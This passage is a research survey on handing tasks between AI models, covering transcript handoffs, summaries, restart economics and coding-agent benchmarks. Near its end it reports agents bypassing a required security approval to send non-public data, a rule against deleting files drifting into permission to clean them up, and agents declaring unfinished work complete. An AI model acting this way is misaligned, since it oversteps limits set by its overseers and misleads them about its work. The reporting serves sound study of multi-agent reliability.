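### The cost of replacing an agent

Training two agents to fit each other increases the compute needed to replace either one. T-STAR used 100 million simulation steps to train the four skills separately and another 100 million to make them fit together. Anyone who then replaces one skill has to repeat some of the second stage.

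How much depends on the method:

| Method | New sender | New receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Widening | Retrain the receiver on the new end states | Train the new receiver on the old sender's end states |
| T-STAR | Steer the new sender toward the receiver's good starts and retrain the receiver | Train a new discriminator and retrain the sender |
| Value-informed chaining | Retrain the chaining policy and value function | Retrain the chaining policy and value function |
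| Transition policies | Perhaps train the receiver's transition policy further | Train one new transition policy |
| SkillWeave | No training, if the new sender can propose several actions | Swap in the new receiver's demonstrated starts |

With widening, a receiver that adapts to a new sender may end in different states, so the skill after it may need retraining too. With steering, retraining can spread to earlier skills, because a sender that learns new end states may need different start states. Under widening, adding a skill at the end of a chain requires the least retraining, as when Nouri and colleagues added placing to picking and lifting.

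Each receiving skill needs only one transition policy, which all senders share. Ten skills therefore need 10 transition policies instead of one for each of the 90 ordered pairs. A new sender may still leave the robot in a state that the existing policy never started from in training.

Yang and colleagues consider repeated fine-tuning impractical for robots that work from camera images, because almost every skill changes the images the next one receives. *LodeStar* (2025), a paper on dexterous robot hands, similarly objects that earlier chaining methods typically need extensive practice, annotated demonstrations or a lot of computing power.

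For language models, the partner may change whenever a provider releases a new version. A sender trained on one receiver's success could learn to write notes that suit only that receiver, perhaps leaving out facts that the receiver usually infers. Training with several different receivers would probably reduce this risk but make the notes fit any one receiver less exactly.

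## What a language model does with another model's transcript

Developers who can't retrain a model can still choose what it reads after a handoff, so it matters how models respond to text that another model wrote. The same three explanations apply to transcripts: unfamiliar input, missing information and bad inherited work. The text may be unfamiliar because the sender lays out its plans differently from the receiver or reasons at greater length. Bad inherited work can be a mistake, a goal that has drifted from the original, or a bad example, such as never checking an answer.

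Comparing a handoff with the receiver working alone can't separate these explanations, because all three may apply at once. A better experiment would copy the same interrupted task many times, leave the files alone, and make one change to the transcript:

| Change to the transcript | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Reword it in the receiver's style but keep every fact, mistake and decision | Unfamiliar text |
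| Add what the sender knew but did not write down | Missing information |
| Correct the mistakes and bad habits but keep the sender's style | Bad content |

No published experiment appears to have separately changed the wording, the information and the mistakes in the same handoffs. Some experiments on coding tasks replace the transcript with a summary, which changes all three at once.

Researchers usually infer from task scores that a transcript is unfamiliar to the model receiving it. In *Reasoning Relay*, Lu, Kim and colleagues (2025) had two models finish solutions to math problems that two other models had begun. They attribute weak results across model families to differences in reasoning style. But one receiver, LLaMA-3.1-8B, did better at every handoff point with text from Gemma-3-4B than with text from LLaMA-3.1-70B, a larger model in its own family. After a late handoff, it solved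 63.8% of the problems with the Gemma text and 50.1% with the LLaMA text. Gemma-3-4B was also more accurate alone, solving 68.1% of the problems against 60.8% for LLaMA-3.1-70B, so the quality of the inherited reasoning explains this result better than its style. The experiment recorded how probable each text was under the sender but not under the receiver, which would have measured unfamiliarity more directly.

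### How predictable one model's text is to another

Perplexity is a more direct measure of unfamiliarity. A token's surprisal is −log of the probability a model gave it, and perplexity is e raised to the average surprisal. A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain to produce exactly this text. A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

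In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) trained small web-browsing agents on a stronger model's corrections. The stronger model rewrote an agent's reasoning, plans, notes and actions from the point where the agent had gone wrong. The small model's perplexity on these corrections was several times its perplexity on its own text. The gap was up to tenfold for reasoning but much smaller for actions, such as clicking a button. The small model had already trained on the stronger model's successful runs, so the gap might be larger for a receiver that has never seen the sender's text. However, the corrections also changed what the agent had decided to do, so some of the gap may come from the different decisions rather than the wording.

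Other measurements vary widely. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper about training models on their own safety reasoning, reports a perplexity of 1.55 for safety examples that Qwen3-1.7B wrote itself and 7.35 for a set based on a teacher model. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), Yang, Lai and colleagues scored six models' reasoning under Qwen-2.5-7B and found average surprisals that correspond to perplexities of about 1.7 to 3.9. The most predictable text came from Magistral-Small rather than either of the two newer Qwen models, so being from the same model family doesn't guarantee that the text will be more predictable.

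A model's own text isn't always the most predictable either. In a comparison of seven models in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), all but two had higher perplexity on their own reasoning than on other models'. This can happen because the average surprisal has two parts:

receiver's average surprisal = H + KL

Here H is the sender's average surprisal at its own text, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between the two models' predictions. A sender that writes plainly and repetitively might have an H of 0.2 and a KL of 0.3. The receiver's average surprisal at that text is then 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. If the receiver's average surprisal at its own text is 0.6, the sender's text is less surprising to it than its own, despite the mismatch.

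Subtracting the sender's own surprisal would give a better measure of unfamiliarity. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) uses a similar correction to detect machine-written text. It divides perplexity by cross-perplexity, a measure of how surprising one model's predictions are to another.

None of these works tests whether receivers fail more often when the inherited text is more surprising, as the unfamiliarity explanation predicts. Models also rarely report that a text isn't theirs. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four open-weight models could detect changes to their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Half of the chains were altered, and one type of alteration replaced the whole chain with another model's reasoning on the same problem. Even when the instructions warned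 of possible changes, the models' judgments were only slightly better than chance, and often not significantly so. Unfamiliar text could still affect what a model writes next, even if the model doesn't report anything.

### Changing the wording or the content

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, came closer to the separating experiment. They collected correct solutions to 600 math problems from each of nine open-weight models, cut them off at five different points, and altered the text. The same model then continued from each altered text eight times.

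The models usually still reached the right answer despite changes to their reasoning. Inserting one correct step from another model had little effect. Rewording the whole chain up to that point while preserving its content lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, even inserting false facts.

The rewording also removed expressions of doubt, such as "wait, let me check," so the models may have done worse because they imitated text with less doubt in it, not because the wording was unfamiliar. About 15% of sentences in untouched reasoning expressed doubt, compared with 7% in the reworded text and 8% in the continuations. For several models, an early rewording also made the reasoning about 60% shorter. In a further test on logic problems, appending "Wait" to the reworded text raised the share of problems that models got right in most attempts. The increase was 3 percentage points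 after an early rewording and 0.2 after a late one.

von Recum and colleagues also passed partial chains between three models. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, got 65% to 68% of the problems right in most attempts, whichever model had written the beginning. The largest, QwQ-32B, got 97% to 99%. Since all the models could solve these problems alone, the chains probably contained little bad content, and the change of author alone made little difference.

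Bad content can lower a model's accuracy even when the style is familiar. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) interrupted a model's reasoning and inserted the start of that model's own reasoning about a different question. On math problems that all 15 models normally solved, average success fell from 100% to 74.9%. A model's ordinary test scores did not predict how well it recovered. AM-Thinking-32B had the best average on the math benchmarks but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time.

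Li and Goyal also gave ten of the models the beginning of a stronger model's correct solution to problems they rarely or never solved on their own. On the math problems that were too hard for all ten, none succeeded more than 9.2% of the time even with this help. The models did no better when the beginning came from a model whose text they had trained on, so unfamiliar style was probably not the main obstacle.

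### The switch matrix

Chat services often change models in the middle of a conversation, for example after an upgrade or an outage. In March 2026, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured the effect for nine models, including several from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Model A wrote every assistant turn except the last, and model B wrote the last. The effect of the handoff is

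Δ(A→B) = average of (score when A wrote the earlier turns − score when B wrote them)

Nine models formed 72 ordered pairs, and each pair handled 200 conversations on each of two benchmarks. In CoQA, models answer ten successive questions about a passage, and the score measures how many words the last answer shares with a reference answer. In Multi-IF, each of three turns adds requirements, such as a length limit or a keyword, and the conversation succeeds only if the model meets all of them.

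| | CoQA | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| Significant effects at the 95% level | 16 of 72 | 18 of 72 |
| Gains | 9 | 16 |
| Losses | 7 | 2 |
| Largest significant gain | 4.2 points (Gemini 3 Flash to GPT-5 nano) | 13.1 points (Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5 nano) |
| Largest significant loss | 4.5 points (GPT-5 nano to DeepSeek V3.2) | 7.6 points (GPT-5 nano to Claude Haiku 4.5) |

If handoffs had no effect, about 3.6 of the 72 pairs would still pass the significance test by chance. But each receiver's eight results share one baseline, so chance results would tend to cluster. GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash account for 13 of the 16 gains on Multi-IF, and unusually poor baseline runs for these two models could have produced some of them.

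Missing information probably doesn't cause these effects, because the receiver has the passage and the whole conversation. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the gains, which outnumber the losses on both benchmarks.

Khraishi and colleagues split each effect into parts:

Δ(A→B) = μ + α(A) + β(B) + ε

The average effect over all pairs is μ. Prefix influence, α, is how much A's turns help or harm receivers in general. Suffix susceptibility, β, is how much B gains or loses from other models' turns in general. The remainder, ε, is specific to the pair. For GPT-5 nano followed by Claude Haiku on Multi-IF, the first three terms predict a loss of 4.6 points, and the actual loss was 7.6. For pairs left out of the fit, these three terms explained about 70% of the variation on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. Some of that explained variation may come from the shared baselines, since a baseline that is too low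 raises all eight of a receiver's effects and therefore its estimated β.

Prefix influence was fairly similar on the two benchmarks (a correlation of about 0.6), but susceptibility was not (about 0.2). On CoQA, for instance, DeepSeek V3.2 scored lower after every other model's turns, but on Multi-IF it scored lower after only one other model's. A receiver that handles inherited conversations well on one task therefore may not do so on another.

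Some models may improve because the earlier turns work as examples. If Claude Sonnet's first two answers follow every formatting rule, GPT-5 nano can continue the pattern, whereas its own answers might already have broken it. The scoring may add to this gain, since Khraishi and colleagues note that the Multi-IF score partly reflects how well the sender met the early requirements. On CoQA, earlier answers may settle which person a question is about. The receiver then tends to stay consistent with those answers instead of rereading the passage, so whether this helps or hurts depends on whether they were right.

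Khraishi and colleagues propose running a replay test before any model change. The operator takes stored conversations, has the new model write the next turn, and compares the result with what the new model does after its own earlier turns. The operator can then avoid model pairs with large losses or add a short instruction at the handoff. They also recommend recording which model wrote each turn and monitoring the first turns after a switch.

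The comparison is harder in real conversations than in a benchmark with fixed user messages. The user might have replied differently if the new model had written the earlier turns, so the operator has no exact baseline.

### Habits that come with the history

Longer tasks can show whether a receiver also adopts the sender's way of working. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that run over several sessions. In the shopping task, an agent buys six compatible products, one per session, on a shared budget. In the travel task, the agent adds travelers one at a time to a joint plan, and in the search task it answers a series of linked questions.

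One model handled the first quarter, half or three-quarters of the sessions. Another then received the full history, including the reasoning, and did the rest. The table shows the change in the receiver's success rate, in percentage points, compared with handling every session itself. Qwen3.5-4B is the weak model in each pair.

| Sender and receiver | Shopping | Travel | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
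| Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-27B | −33.4 (−14.5) | −23.3 (−12.0) | −2.1 (−1.4) |
| Qwen3.5-4B to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | −14.8 (−5.8) | −13.4 (−0.6) | −5.5 (−3.9) |
| Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-4B | +34.6 (+23.5) | +11.7 (+7.6) | +2.9 (+2.0) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Qwen3.5-4B | +29.3 (+20.3) | +8.9 (+8.0) | +9.8 (+7.1) |

Histories from the stronger model helped, while those from the weaker model hurt. The figures in parentheses cover only the cases where both models, working alone, had succeeded and failed in the same sessions before the handoff. The effects are mostly smaller there but point the same way, so the sender's results don't fully explain them. The inherited work can still differ in these matched cases, because two agents can fail the same session by buying different wrong products, which leave different amounts of money for the next session.

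Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B come from different families but are about equally capable on the shopping task, where they succeeded alone in 65.8% and 62.1% of sessions. A handoff between them lowered success by only 2.1 points in one direction and 0.5 in the other, which suggests that unfamiliar text matters little here.

Choi and colleagues call the adoption of a sender's habits behavior transfer and measure it as

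π = (v(X→Y) − v(Y)) / (v(X) − v(Y))

where v(X) and v(Y) are the averages of some behavior when sender X and receiver Y work alone, and v(X→Y) is Y's average after it inherits X's history. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the receiver now matches the sender. Alone, Qwen3.5-4B used 3.8 words per product search and Qwen3.5-27B used 8.2. With the small model's history, the large one used about 4.5 words, a shift of 0.85. With the large model's history, the small one used about 7.9, a shift of 0.94. The large model also mentioned verification about as rarely as the small one after inheriting its history.

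Most of the measured behaviors were ones on which the two Qwen models clearly differed when each worked alone. The results therefore show that many habits transfer, but not how much of a model's behavior transfers. They also don't prove that the habits caused the changes in success.

Editing the history partly tests this. Choi and colleagues either deleted the sender's reasoning or replaced each session with a summary, and both edits reduced behavior transfer. The table shows average success over the three tasks.

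| Sender and receiver | Receiver's own history | Full history | Reasoning deleted | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-27B | 43.3% | 23.7% | 25.3% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 49.8% | 38.6% | 38.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-4B | 12.2% | 28.6% | 12.5% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Qwen3.5-4B | 12.2% | 28.2% | 15.1% | 16.9% |

On the shopping task, the small model succeeded in 47.5% of sessions with the full history of Qwen3.5-27B but only 10.7% with summaries, below its own rate of 12.9%. It inherited the same purchases either way, so it needed something from the full history besides good earlier work, perhaps the example of how to search or details that the summaries left out.

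### What the 0.93 correlation means

Choi and colleagues measured how much the receiver's success rate changed after a handoff, compared with its success rate alone. Across 18 combinations of handoff and task, this change had a correlation of 0.93 with the sender's success rate alone minus the receiver's. The correlation was 0.91 with earlier successes matched.

Subtracting the same number on both axes can create a correlation by itself. If a receiver's measured baseline is too low by chance, both differences are too high. Even if the three success rates were unrelated and equally variable, the expected correlation would be about 0.5.

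Comparing two senders for the same receiver avoids the problem because it needs no baseline. In four of the six such comparisons the results allow, the sender that did better alone also led to the better result. The largest difference was on the shopping task, where Qwen3.5-27B succeeded in 60.0% of sessions when it took over from Gemma and 28.7% when it took over from Qwen3.5-4B. In the two exceptions, the senders' own success rates were within six points of each other. A much stronger sender seems to help, but 0.93 probably overstates how closely the effect follows the gap in ability.

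### Summarizing only the weaker model's history

Based on these results, Choi and colleagues designed DASH (Direction- and Authorship-aware Summarization of History), a rule for tasks in which two models take turns. When the stronger model takes over, DASH summarizes the weaker model's sessions and keeps the stronger model's sessions in full. When the weaker model takes over, it receives the history unchanged, including any earlier summaries.

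Suppose the order is weak, strong, weak, strong. At the first handoff, the software summarizes the weak model's opening sessions. At the second, the weak model receives that summary and the strong model's full sessions. At the third, the software summarizes the weak model's latest sessions, and the strong model can still read its own earlier work in full. A simpler rule, DiSH, would also summarize the strong model's work at the third handoff.

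Choi and colleagues tested four pairs of models on shopping and travel, starting with either the weaker or the stronger model, for a total of 16 settings. DASH scored higher than passing on the full history in every setting, by an average of 6.4 points. The average difference was 9.7 points when the weaker model went first and 3.2 when the stronger one did. DASH scored higher than DiSH in 11 settings, the same in one and lower in four, and averaged 2.4 points higher overall. They ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

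To apply the rule, a developer must know which model is stronger on the task. Gemma-4-31B was slightly better than Qwen3.5-27B at shopping, but at travel planning Gemma succeeded in 24.8% of sessions and Qwen in 51.8%.

A stronger model's history can also contain a bad habit. On a set of physics problems, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did better with the full history of the weaker Qwen3.5-4B (52.7%) than with its own (44.9%). DeepSeek sometimes reasoned until it hit the length limit, which cut off its answer. This happened in 15.2% of later sessions with its own history and 6.3% with Qwen's. Using Qwen's history instead of its own raised DeepSeek's success rate by 19.1 points when its own history contained a cut-off answer, and by 1.7 points when it didn't.

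## Passing on the transcript, a summary or only the work in coding tasks

Two 2026 studies of coding tasks measured how much the sender's transcript helps a receiver that already has the edited files, and their results seem to conflict. Ganz and colleagues found that strong models do better without a weaker model's transcript, while KC and Budathoki found that receivers solve more tasks with less effort when they have the sender's transcript.

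### Two model pairs in both directions

Ganz and colleagues used the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which are real bug reports and feature requests with tests that check whether a solution works. They paired a cheap model with a stronger one from the same company: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. They tested handoffs in both directions within each pair.

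They switched models at seven points, from the 5th to the 50th percentile of the starting model's usual run length on tasks of similar difficulty. On tasks of medium difficulty, Haiku handed over after 35 to 66 steps and Luna after 8 to 11. A step is one call to the model. Some runs ended before the switch, so the comparison covers only tasks whose runs reached the switch under all four ways of passing on context.

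The main measure is quality recovery, the share of the gap between the two models that the handoff closes:

100 × (R − R_weak) / (R_strong − R_weak)

Here R is the success rate after the handoff, and the other two terms are each model's success rate when working alone on the same tasks. When Sol took over Luna's files without the transcript, it solved 79.7% of the tasks. Luna alone solved 58.7% and Sol alone 83.7%, so the recovery is 21 / 25, or 84%. The published figures average the recoveries calculated at each switch point, so they can differ slightly from a recovery calculated from average success rates.

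| Passed on with the files | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Sender's summary | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Receiver's summary | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| No transcript | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

Removing the transcript raised Opus's success rate by 3.1 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 5.0) and Sol's by 12.2 (9.2 to 15.4). It lowered Haiku's by 4.7 points and Luna's by 5.6. Opus did not do measurably better with no transcript than with Haiku's summary, so only the Sol results show a clear advantage for passing on the files alone.

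With the full transcript, strong receivers recovered less after later switches. Opus recovered 57% of the gap at the three earliest switch points and 39% at the other four, while Sol's recovery fell from 44% to 30%. Without the transcript, the declines were smaller, from 69% to 60% for Opus and from 87% to 82% for Sol. The larger decline may be because longer transcripts contain more wrong turns, but the set of tasks also changes, because quick runs end before a late switch.

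### What the handoff costs

This table gives the success rate and average cost per task for the weak-to-strong direction.

| Option | Claude pair | GPT pair |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 |
| Strong model alone | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 |
| Continue with full transcript | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 |
| Continue with sender's summary | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 |
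| Continue with receiver's summary | 69.6%, $0.98 | 68.8%, $0.43 |
| Continue with files only | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 |
| Abandon the work, restart with strong model | 79.2%, $0.90 | 83.7%, $0.51 |

Ganz and colleagues calculated the last row without new runs. They took the results of the strong model working alone and added the cost of the weak model's work up to the switch. For the Claude pair, restarting cost just over half as much as continuing with the full transcript, and the solve rate was 10 points higher. Even letting Haiku finish and then running Opus from scratch would have cost only $1.12.

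The full transcript is expensive because the strong model has to process it again at every step. With the full transcript, each of Opus's steps cost 2.2 times as much as with a summary by Haiku, although the number of steps was similar. For Sol, the ratio was 1.6. Providers charge less for text that the same model has recently processed, but a new model can't use the old one's cache. *TurnCost* (2026) points out that three published systems for switching between models ignore caching when they calculate costs.

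When a stronger model handed off to a weaker one, the transcript saved work. Without it, Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps after the switch as it did with Opus's summary, and Luna took twice as many as with Sol's. With the full transcript, Haiku reached 65.6% at $0.51 per task, while Haiku alone reached 54.6% at $0.41 and Opus alone reached 75.8% at $0.85. Luna reached 81.0% at $0.41 with the full transcript, but Sol alone reached 85.8% for only six cents more.

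### Web search and late requirements

Results differed on other kinds of task. On 200 questions from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Sol recovered 95.8% of the gap with Luna's full transcript. Luna's search results may have misled Sol less than Luna's reasoning about code did, because they came from web pages. But inheriting 23 steps saved Sol only three of the 33 it would have needed from scratch, so restarting was still cheaper. When Luna took over from Sol, it recovered 56.7% of the gap and kept 76.8% of its cost advantage over Sol.

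Ganz and colleagues tested only the full transcript here. BrowseComp leaves no edited files, so dropping the transcript would amount to a restart.

They also used 535 tasks in which a user reveals the requirements one turn at a time. For the Claude pair, the weak-to-strong handoff recovered 86% of the gap and the strong-to-weak handoff only 31%. Only the model that acts last receives all the requirements. Even when Opus answered only the final turn, it recovered 56% to 100% of the gap on the four kinds of task where the two models differed enough to compare.

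### Rediscovering what the sender knew

KC and Budathoki interrupted Qwen3.6-27B on 75 of the longer SWE-bench Verified tasks. They did so after its first edit to the source code, after the first test result that followed an edit, and after its first edit in response to a failed test, which occurred in 31 runs. This gave 181 handoff points. At each one, three receivers continued from the same files, once with each of four views of the earlier work, for 2,172 runs in total.

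The table gives the share of tasks solved and the median number of agent events, which include both the model's actions and the tools' responses.

| Passed on with the files | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B | Devstral-Small-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.4%, 99 events | 42.5%, 49 events | 34.3%, 175 events |
| Full transcript | 52.5%, 41 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 49.2%, 73 events |
| Free-form summary | 51.4%, 53 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 123 events |
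| Structured note | 50.8%, 55 events | 43.6%, 39 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

Every form of context reduced the median number of events, by 20% to 59%. The gains in solved tasks were less consistent. They were statistically significant for all three receivers with the transcript, but only for Devstral with either kind of note. The significance tests treat the 181 handoff points as independent, although they come from 75 tasks, so the results somewhat overstate the strength of the evidence.

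Across the three receivers, passing on the transcript led to a net gain of 50 solved runs over passing on the files alone. Only 23 of these came from completing unfinished work. Another 15 came from handoff points where the sender had already solved the task and the receiver only had to avoid breaking the solution. The remaining 12 came from the ten points where the sender had broken something that used to work. For Devstral, leaving finished work intact accounted for 11 runs of the gain, and finishing the rest accounted for 12.

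Structured notes did not consistently beat free-form summaries. In one task, only the receiver with the structured note succeeded, because the note named the bug, the relevant test and the doubtful part of the fix. In another, the structured note left it unclear whether the fix had passed its tests, and the receiver with that note failed while those with the summary or the transcript succeeded.

With the transcript, the first prompt had a median length of 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 with either kind of note. But the transcript still halved the tokens Qwen read over a typical run, from 1.63 million to 811,000, because Qwen needed fewer steps. The notes reduced the total further, to 602,000 and 660,000, not counting the tokens used to write them.

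### Why transcripts helped in one study and hurt in the other

The two studies conflict partly because they measured different outcomes. After the switch from Luna, Sol took about 7 steps with the transcript and 15 without it, but its solve rate was 12 percentage points lower with the transcript. The transcript therefore reduced effort, as it did in KC and Budathoki's study, but a receiver can also finish sooner because it accepts a wrong answer. The difference in measures doesn't explain why the solve rate rose with the transcript in one study and fell in the other when the receiver was stronger.

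The gap in capability probably matters most. In the weak-to-strong comparison, Haiku and Luna were 18 to 25 points behind their receivers on the tasks. Qwen and Gemma are close in capability. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, measured their success rates on SWE-bench Verified at 66.6% and 62.2%. Devstral did worst with the files alone, so Qwen to Devstral was probably a strong-to-weak handoff. The transcript helped most there, which agrees with what Ganz and colleagues found for handoffs in that direction. KC and Budathoki also tested the reverse handoff, from Devstral to Qwen, and the transcript again saved effort, but they give no solved rates for this pair.

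They also gave receivers the transcript as a block of text labelled as a previous agent's history, with a warning to check its claims. In the other experiment, the transcript looked like the receiver's own earlier turns. When Ganz and colleagues added a short notice saying that a different model had done the work, Opus's recovery rose only from 48% to 55%. But the notice came after the transcript, which still appeared as Opus's own turns, and it did not tell Opus to check anything. The full effect of labelling is therefore unknown.

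The timing of the switch may also matter. KC and Budathoki often stopped the sender just after it had learned something that the files don't show, such as a failed test. For Devstral, the transcript's advantage was 19 points when the switch came after an edit that followed a failed test, and 11 points when it came after the first edit. Ganz and colleagues switched after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the sender had just learned anything.

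The models' capabilities best explain why the transcript helped weak receivers and hurt strong ones, because both results came from a single experiment that presented the transcript and scored the results the same way in both directions. Labelling, switch points and outcome measures could still change the size of the effect. It is less clear whether the sender's or the receiver's capability matters, since reversing a pair changes both. A transcript may hurt because a weak model wrote it, or because a strong receiver has little need of it.

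To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to have one receiver take over from senders of different strengths, and show it the same transcripts both as its own turns and as labelled history. Choi and colleagues, who found that receivers pick up their senders' habits, varied the sender in this way but not the labelling.

Other experiments partly support the capability explanation. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes stronger models taking over failed command-line tasks from GPT-4o mini. They did best when given only the machine as GPT-4o mini had left it, worse when also given a summary of its actions, and worst when given its full history. Because every inherited run had failed, the results are weak evidence about histories that contain good work. In *ContinuityBench*, which interrupts tasks and has GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash resume them, a structured summary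 beat the summary plus full history in 11 of 18 settings, which is close enough to half that it could be chance.

Strong models can also abandon a weak model's approach. In one example from *LEASH* (2026), a weak agent spent 23 steps browsing for an office-software extension without installing it. The strong agent that took over installed it from the command line instead. The example is one of a few hand-picked successes, so it doesn't show how often strong models do this.

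### Files can mislead without a transcript

Even without the transcript, the receiver still inherits the sender's mistakes in the files. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 198 cases in which an agent had declared its work complete but the work failed hidden tests. Five other agents then received the original request and the files or machine as the first agent had left them, without being told about the earlier attempt. They also did the same tasks from a clean start.

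On the repository tasks, the inherited work lowered success rates by 21 to 54 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, fell from 72.2% to 20.0%. The median inherited solution already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. Depending on the agent, 59% to 88% of the failed runs ended with exactly the same tests failing as at the start. The agents passed 73% to 88% of those tests when they began from a clean start.

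The agents looked at the inherited changes but mostly worked within them. They rarely edited files that the sender should have changed but hadn't, and none discarded the sender's changes to the repository and started over, although they could have. Li, Liu and colleagues call this acceptance bias. Their results concern failed work that looks finished, which is probably more misleading than work that an experimenter interrupts partway. The results also don't show whether a warning that the work might be wrong would help.

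### When to continue, summarize or restart

The money already spent on the sender is gone whatever happens next, so only future costs and chances of success matter. A restart is worthwhile if

V × (p_restart − p_continue) > c_restart − c_continue

where V is the value of a solved task, p is the chance of success and c is the remaining cost. In the Claude weak-to-strong handoff, a restart cost 15 cents more than continuing from the sender's summary and raised success by 7.4 points. It therefore pays if a solved task is worth more than about $2 (0.15 / 0.074). For the GPT pair, the threshold is $1.61. Restarting has a lower threshold against every other way of continuing, and against the full Claude transcript it is both cheaper and more successful.

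For most software work, a strong model that takes over from a much weaker one should start from the original task. If restarting is too expensive, the developer can keep the files and pass on either a summary or no history. The summary was cheaper for both pairs, but removing the history helped Sol much more. On the hardest tasks, Opus cost less when it continued with a summary or the files alone than when it did the whole task itself, but this result comes from only about 24 tasks per switch point.

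Restarting discards less work when the switch comes early. In *SWE-Router*, Son, Yoon and colleagues (2026) let a weak model work for three turns and use its progress to predict whether it will succeed. If they predict failure, a strong model starts again from the original task. They chose a restart partly because a weak model's reasoning can bias the strong one toward its mistakes, but they did not compare restarting with continuing from the weak model's work.

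The same calculation applies to strong-to-weak handoffs, where the alternative is to keep the strong model. Keeping Opus cost 34 cents more than handing its full transcript to Haiku and raised success by 10.2 points, so the handoff makes sense only if a solved task is worth less than about $3.30. For Sol and Luna, the limit is $1.25. A weak model that does take over should get the full transcript or a summary along with the files.

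Restarting with the same model has no built-in advantage, since the new attempt is about as likely to succeed as the old one was. Wang, Lyu and colleagues stopped Qwen3.6-27B whenever a small monitoring model predicted failure. Restarting from scratch barely changed the success rate, from 66.6% to 66.8%. When the new run could also inspect the old edits and apply or ignore them, success rose to 71.8%. Much of the difference came from false alarms, in which the monitor stopped runs that would have succeeded. After a restart from scratch, 27.5% of these runs failed, compared with 8.8% when the old edits were available. Restarting with the old edits used 44% more tokens than uninterrupted runs, while restarting from scratch used 18% more.

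A restart can also help after a user has corrected the agent several times. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends one when new corrections no longer change the agent's basic interpretation of the task. The new run should start from the current requirements instead of a conversation that mixes old and new versions of them.

Between models of similar ability, the evidence favors passing on the full transcript, labelled as another agent's history, as long as it fits. If it doesn't fit, a structured summary is usually better than the most recent part of the transcript, though it can leave out a requirement. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries with recent transcript sections of equal length for six receivers. With the summary, all six were better at finding the relevant code, and five were better at continuing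 correctly from earlier decisions and actions. All six did better still on the continuation tasks with the full history. However, those tasks were synthetic, and the receivers reported on file work without editing any files.

None of this supports restarting a task after the sender has done something irreversible. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has paid an invoice but not yet sent the receipt. A new agent that starts from the original request may pay again, and one that sees only the payment may treat the task as complete. The receiver needs a record of what the sender has already done, which choices the user has confirmed, and what remains to be done.

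## Requirements and goals that weaken in a handoff

A receiver with a record of all the remaining work can still go wrong if the record mentions a requirement without making clear that it is binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of agents that have to send a vendor summary outside the company before a deadline. The summary covers non-public security controls, and company policy requires a security review before anyone shares it.

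1. A reviewer reads the full policy, finds that the approval is missing, and marks this as a blocker. The safe alternative is to request approval.
2. A second agent writes the handoff note. It mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality that can follow later, and instructs the next agent to send the summary.
3. The executor sees the note but not the policy. It acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

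A check for unfamiliar input would probably miss this failure, because the note is ordinary office prose and its perplexity may be no higher than that of a correct note. A search for missing topics would also miss it, because the note mentions approval. In options terminology, the initiation set for sending excludes every state without approval, but the note makes such a state look acceptable. The fault lies in the inherited work, because the note misstates what the missing approval means.

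*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls the broader problem constraint drift. A rule may still appear in a prompt or summary but no longer govern the relevant action. In one example, an instruction not to delete files outside the authentication code becomes an instruction to clean up irrelevant files. A single agent can also lose rules when it summarizes its own history to save space, as *Governance Decay* (2026) and *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describe.

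### Scoring the note and the action separately

Sun and colleagues divide a blocker into four parts:

- The stop status tells the next agent not to act yet. Here, it must not send the summary.
- The prerequisite is what has to happen first, which is the security approval.
- The authority is whoever can resolve the problem, in this case the security reviewers.
- The fallback is what the agent may do in the meantime, such as requesting approval.

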